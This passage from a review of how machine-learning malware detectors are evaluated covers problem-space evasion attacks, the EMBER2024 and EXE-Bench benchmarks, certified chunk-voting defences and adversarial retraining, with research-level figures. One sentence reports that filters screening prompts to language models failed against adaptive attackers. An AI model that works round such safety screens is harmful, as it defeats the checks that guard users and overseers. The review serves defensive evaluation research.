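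The buyer can't infer that only one attack in 100 will succeed. The test set was not a random sample of the attacks that a particular company will face, and its authors had not altered the files in response to the product's verdicts. Someone deciding how far to rely on the 99% would also want to know:

- when the laboratory collected the malware, how it chose the files and whether the product had to stop them from running;
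- how many clean files the product examined, and which kinds it flagged;
- how many altered files got past the product, what the attacker knew and how many attempts the testers allowed;
- whether the altered malware still worked, and whether the product raised more false alarms when the vendor adjusted it to stop such files;
- how quickly detection falls without updates, and how long the vendor takes to repair a bypass.

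Without the number of clean files, a buyer can't estimate how many of the product's alarms will be false where malware is rare.

Evasion results are the hardest of these facts to obtain for a named product. Fleshman and colleagues had such results for four products that companies were using, but the licence agreements prohibited them from naming the products.

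## 2020–2026: benchmarks that score attack, time and speed beside accuracy

Several groups had checked that their altered malware still worked, but they had no shared definition of a valid attack. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) supplied one. It separates the feature space, where an attacker edits the numbers that a detector calculates from a file, from the problem space, where the attacker edits the file itself. The difference hardly matters for photographs, whose features are usually the pixels themselves, but it matters a great deal for software because many combinations of features don't correspond to any working program.

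### What counts as an attack

Suppose an Android detector has a yes-or-no feature for each system function an app can call. Changing a "no" to a "yes" requires the attacker to add code containing the call, while changing a "yes" to a "no" may require removing code that the malware needs. Added code also tends to bring other features, which the extended version of the paper calls side-effect features, and some of these may make the app look more suspicious. Šrndić and Laskov had encountered the same problem with PDFs.

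McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, summarise the definition as four requirements. The attacker must:

- use only changes that somebody could make in practice;
- preserve the malware's original behaviour;
- produce a program that looks plausible to a person inspecting it;
- make changes that survive any cleaning-up the defender does before scoring the file, such as deleting code that never runs.

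This made robustness easier to measure, because the requirements give researchers a way to decide which altered versions of a file should count towards a detector's worst-case error. Researchers can then run several attacks with the same permitted changes, or one attack on several detectors, and compare the results.

McFadden and colleagues compared attacks on Android malware detectors under the same conditions. Every attack could add the same fragments of code from benign apps and make 20 queries per app, which returned only a verdict. Across 1,764 combinations of target detector and practice detector, their own attack evaded detection with 78.8% of the malware. The rates for two earlier attacks were 61.5% and 56.6%, and the rate for choosing fragments at random was 59.4%. The earlier attacks were at a disadvantage because their designers had assumed access to the target's scores. Still,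 the random result suggests that a high evasion rate can depend more on which changes a researcher permits than on how well an attack chooses among them.

Few researchers had worked on the problem when Pierazzi and colleagues took it up. In the conference version of their paper (2020), they counted more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning from the previous six years. Only about 40 concerned malware, and many of those altered only features.

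### Malware that scanners had missed

Better test files can make an ordinary evaluation harder without an attack. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million Windows, Linux, Android and PDF files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Detectors train on files from the first 52 weeks and are tested on files from the last 12. Each week contributes equal numbers of malicious and benign files, which keeps the two classes matched in time but makes malware far more common than in most places where a detector would run.

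The collection also has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files. None of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged these files at first, but at least five unrelated products did when they scanned them again 30 or more days later. Joyce and colleagues tested a detector made of boosted decision trees on the ordinary malware and then on the challenge malware, with the same benign files each time:

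| Measure | Ordinary test malware | Challenge malware |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.997 | 0.954 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.997 | 0.572 |

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all detection rates. Part of the fall to 0.572 in the second row comes from the different mixes of files in the two columns, rather than from the challenge malware being harder to detect. Half of the ordinary test files are malicious, so a detector that scored files at random would get an area of about 0.5. The challenge test has 6,315 malicious files and 303,000 benign ones, so random scores would get about 0.02.

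ROC area does not depend on the ratio of malicious to benign files, so it is the fairer guide to how much harder the files are, although Joyce and colleagues write that it misrepresents performance because of this imbalance. The share of malicious-benign pairs in which the benign file scored higher rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. Precision-recall area is more useful for judging the alarms an analyst would receive. On the Android challenge files, a detector trained only on Android apps had a higher ROC area than one trained on every format, 0.91 against 0.87, but its precision-recall area was much lower, 0.24 against 0.76. The Android-only detector must have given very high scores to some benign apps, and with about 94 benign apps for every malicious one, those false alarms outnumber the correct ones.

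The challenge set is a good test of unfamiliar malware, but it doesn't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. Its files got past commercial scanners, but nobody altered them in response to the detector that Joyce and colleagues trained. Some may have gone unnoticed only because they were new. The set leaves out malware that every product still missed on the later scan, which the labelling rule would count as benign. It also draws on all 64 weeks, so many of its files are no newer than the training data.

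### EXE-Bench

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) included attack, time and speed in the scoring of *EXE-Bench*. They trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files, those from the 2017 edition of EMBER that they could retrieve from VirusTotal. They gave each detector four scores between 0 and 1.

The clean score, $P$, is the F1 score on a held-out tenth of the EMBER files. Where possible, the researchers set each detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%.

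The temporal score uses 43,504 programs from another collection, dated from January 2019 to April 2022 and divided into ten four-month periods. If period $i$ has $n_i$ programs out of $n$, and the detector's F1 score there is $F_{1,i}$, then

$$T=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,F_{1,i}$$

Unlike the area under time, this average gives more weight to periods with more files. Ponte and colleagues justify the change with an example in which a detector has an F1 score of 0 in a period with two files and 0.8 in a period with a hundred. The area under time is 0.4, and the weighted score is 0.78.

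For the robustness score, they altered malware and counted how many files each detector still flagged. They measured the size of an alteration, $\varepsilon$, as the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that produces it. If $D(\varepsilon)$ is the detection rate on files altered within that limit, the score is the area under its curve, divided by the largest alteration in the benchmark:

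$$R=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}D(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

This is close to the curve that Biggio and colleagues had drawn for PDFs in 2013, with bytes in place of keywords.

The speed score depends on $t$, the average number of seconds that a detector takes to judge a file on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The overall score is the plain average of all four:

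$$I=e^{-t}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{P+T+R+I}{4}$$

Here are six of the 30 detectors:

| Detector | Clean | Later files | Under attack | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER's boosted trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads the first 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv, a network that imitates byte n-grams | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
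| ResNet18, a network that reads the file as a grey image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn with random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

Clean scores alone give almost no reason to choose one of these detectors over another. MalConv matches EMBER's trees to two decimal places on unaltered files, but scores 0.18 under attack against their 0.80. ResNet18 is only 0.02 behind on unaltered files, but even the weakest attacks defeated it. Ponte and colleagues explain that cutting a program into rows of pixels puts unrelated bytes next to each other, and that inserting a block of material easily disrupts the patterns the network uses.

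They conclude that features designed by experts still beat networks that learn from raw bytes. EMBER's trees had the best score on everything except speed, which is a strong result for that detector. But EMBER was the only one of the 30 detectors with expert-designed features. The others were five networks and 24 modified versions of four of those networks. Testing one or two more feature-based detectors would have shown whether the approach has an advantage in general.

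### How far the scores can be trusted

The choice of equal weights implies some odd trade-offs. MalConv and ResNet18 differ by 0.17 in their scores under attack, and MalConv would lose the same amount by slowing from about 0.02 to 0.21 seconds per file, which few users would notice. On the published scores, BBDnn would overtake EMBER's trees if speed counted for a little over 30% of the total instead of 25% and the other three scores split the rest equally. When the researchers left speed out, BBDnn with random deletion rose from 22nd place to 4th. They publish a dashboard where readers can set their own weights, which is a better use of the data than the single ranking.

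The clean and temporal scores don't isolate the effect of time. Ponte and colleagues split the EMBER files at random, so a detector can train on later files than those in its test, a weakness *TESSERACT* had criticised. The temporal score uses files from a different source, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.52 may reflect how each collection was put together as well as the age of the detector. The F1 scores of the six best detectors rose and fell from one period to the next instead of declining steadily, which fits a mixture of causes. Weighting by files also gives more influence to periods with more files, and the last four months supply 43% of the programs. The dates come from the files themselves, and a malware author can forge them.

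The researchers limited the benchmark's attacks to 500 queries per file and gave the attacker no access to a detector's inner workings. They used 5,000 programs with no sign of packing, from the same collection as the training data, so the robustness scores are weak evidence about packed malware. An attacker would presumably prefer a small change that worked, but small changes count for very little in the area because alterations ran to several megabytes. If the largest alteration were 5 million bytes, the first 5,000 would make up only 0.1% of the score.

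BBDnn's high score may also be partly due to the choice of attacks. The model reads only the start of a file, and the attacks probably inserted much of their material after that point. An attack aimed at the start could give a different result.

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher evasion against detectors trained on a later edition of EMBER's features, using a different collection of decision trees. The detectors were 90% to 100% accurate on unaltered files from three malware families, but an automated attack got 77% to 96% of the malware past them. The researchers chose these families because the attack was known to work on them, so the figures don't estimate its success on malware in general. Ponte and colleagues left that attack out of their benchmark because it sometimes breaks the programs it alters.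 Some of the evasive files may therefore not have been working malware, though probably not enough is known to say how many. The 0.80 figure describes how EMBER's trees fared against the attacks in one benchmark, and a different attack could evade them far more often.

### What a certificate guarantees

Surviving a few attacks sets no upper limit on worst-case error, but a proof can, and 24 of the detectors in EXE-Bench belong to designs that make such proofs possible. One design cuts a file into chunks, judges each chunk separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose a malicious file has 12 chunks, of which 10 vote "malicious" and 2 vote "benign". An attacker who rewrites bytes in $k$ chunks can change at most $k$ votes, so the verdict is safe as long as

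$$10-k>2+k$$

which holds for up to three chunks. No amount of ingenuity in choosing the bytes can get around this. The defender doesn't need to predict the attack, as PDFrate's designers had to when they trained on examples of it.

However, a certificate applies only to one file and to a stated kind and amount of change. An attacker who inserts material instead of replacing it may shift the rest of the file across chunk boundaries and change more votes than the calculation allows. A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, so if 10 of the 12 chunks in a malicious file vote "benign", the same calculation certifies the wrong verdict.

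A second design makes many copies of the file, randomly deletes or masks bytes in each, and takes a vote over the copies. Its guarantee is statistical, so it holds with high probability instead of certainty. The versions of BBDnn show what the two designs cost:

| Version of BBDnn | Clean | Later files | Under attack | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
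| Random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Random masking | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

Using chunks barely slowed the detector because each chunk is small. Random deletion took about three seconds per file, since the detector had to classify 100 copies, and random masking also greatly lowered the score without an attack. All three versions did worse under attack than the ordinary network. This is consistent with their guarantees, because some attacks inserted far more material than a certificate would cover. Much of that material came from benign programs, so many chunks or copies probably contained enough of it to vote "benign".

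Attacking the certifiable detectors directly would have taken too much computing, so the researchers tested them only on files they had altered to evade other detectors. That gave the certifiable detectors an advantage, since an attacker who targeted them would probably have done better. But the comparison was also unfair to them, because the score didn't count their guarantee. Measuring it for the random-deletion versions would have taken around 4,000 copies of every file. A buyer worried about small changes might reasonably prefer a proven limit to a higher score against a few chosen attacks.

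### Retraining for new malware and retraining for attackers

A vendor can keep up with ordinary change by retraining on recent files, and can prepare for attackers by retraining on altered ones, which researchers call adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues compared the two on Android apps from 2021 to 2024, with malware making up 10%. For the monthly updates they labelled 400 new apps, choosing those the detector was least sure about. These are averages over three years:

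| Training | Area under time (F1) | Evasion, attacker who had full access | Evasion, attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly updates | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, then updates with new altered malware each month | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

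Monthly updates nearly doubled the area under time but hardly reduced evasion. Adversarial training almost eliminated evasion but did little to prevent ageing. Ordinary updates after adversarial training made the detector somewhat easier to evade again, presumably because it learned nothing about attacks from the new files. Only the last method did well against both ageing and evasion.

The evasion rates near zero are less reassuring than they look because both attackers kept using the methods they had learned at the start. When the researchers let an attacker with full access learn new methods against the adversarially trained detectors, evasion averaged 9.9%. In another trial, they trained the detectors against only half of the available code fragments. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, and one with the full set succeeded 91.3%. Similarly, some detectors that screen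 prompts to language models for harmful requests have done well on fixed collections of attacks and then failed against attackers who adapted to them.

McFadden and colleagues calculated in advance how each code fragment would change an app's features, then ran their attacks on those features. They argue that every result corresponds to a working app, because the attacker only adds code taken from real apps. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't the same as running each altered app, as Xu and colleagues had done with PDFs.

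Jurečková and colleagues tested whether repeating adversarial training helps. After each round, they ran the attack again on the retrained detector and added the new evasive files to the training set, until the attack produced no more.

| Malware family | Evasion before retraining | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
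| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

For DCRat, one round barely helped, although the detector was 99% accurate on unaltered files. More rounds worked very well without lowering that accuracy. However, the percentages imply only about 50 malicious test files per family, and a true evasion rate of 3% would produce no evasions in a sample that small about one time in five. The researchers also used the same attack for training and testing. McFadden's trial with new fragments gives good reason to doubt that evasion would stay near zero if the attack method changed.

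Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tried exactly such a change. Their detector adjusts to new Windows malware each month with the help of 500 newly labelled files. They attacked it in two ways, by slightly altering the features it calculates and by altering the programs themselves. The results are averages over five months and three thresholds:

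| Defence | Evasion, altered features | Evasion, altered programs | Detection rate, unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Training on altered features | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Training on altered recent programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Training on altered older and recent programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each defence worked only against the attack it was built for. Even against that attack, evasion rose from 3.2% to about 76% when the attacker made changes to the features four times as large as those in training. The last defence in the table gave a small improvement in exchange for missing more than two thirds of unaltered malware. It also took 77 times as long to train as the undefended detector, and its evasion rate alone reflects neither drawback.

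The 100% figures need the caution that Pierazzi and colleagues recommended. The detector turns each program into an image, and the first attack adjusts the image directly. Some adjusted images may not correspond to any working program, so these figures may greatly overstate the danger from real files. The 12.9% figure comes from altered programs and is closer to what an attacker could achieve. However, the sample was small because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors caught. In one month at the strictest threshold, that was 54 files.

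They credit the low 12.9% partly to the detector's image-reading network, which they think is insensitive to small, scattered changes. That network is a ResNet-18, the same design that scored 0.01 under attack in EXE-Bench. The two detectors were trained differently and faced different attacks, so neither result disproves the other. But someone who read only one of the papers could conclude that the design is naturally robust, or that it is hopeless.

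### What papers report now

These studies show that researchers can measure clean detection, ageing, evasion and speed together. None of them counts how many papers from 2025 and 2026 still report only clean scores, and their evidence on this is indirect. Ponte and colleagues write that most evaluations of Windows detectors use a single test set, that few follow a detector over time and that those with attacks usually try only particular strategies. Li and colleagues say that methods for keeping detectors up to date have been judged only by clean accuracy. Both groups were introducing work meant to fill these gaps, so they had some reason to emphasise them.

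Joyce and colleagues used a language model to help identify the subjects of papers that cite the first EMBER data set. About 36% concerned defence, such as classifying malware, and 18% concerned attacks, such as evading a detector. Research on evasion is therefore no longer rare, but the categories don't record whether a paper about defence includes an attack or which measures it used. Finding out would require reading a representative sample of recent papers and noting whether each one tests on later files and altered malware, much as Arp and colleagues did for their 30 papers.
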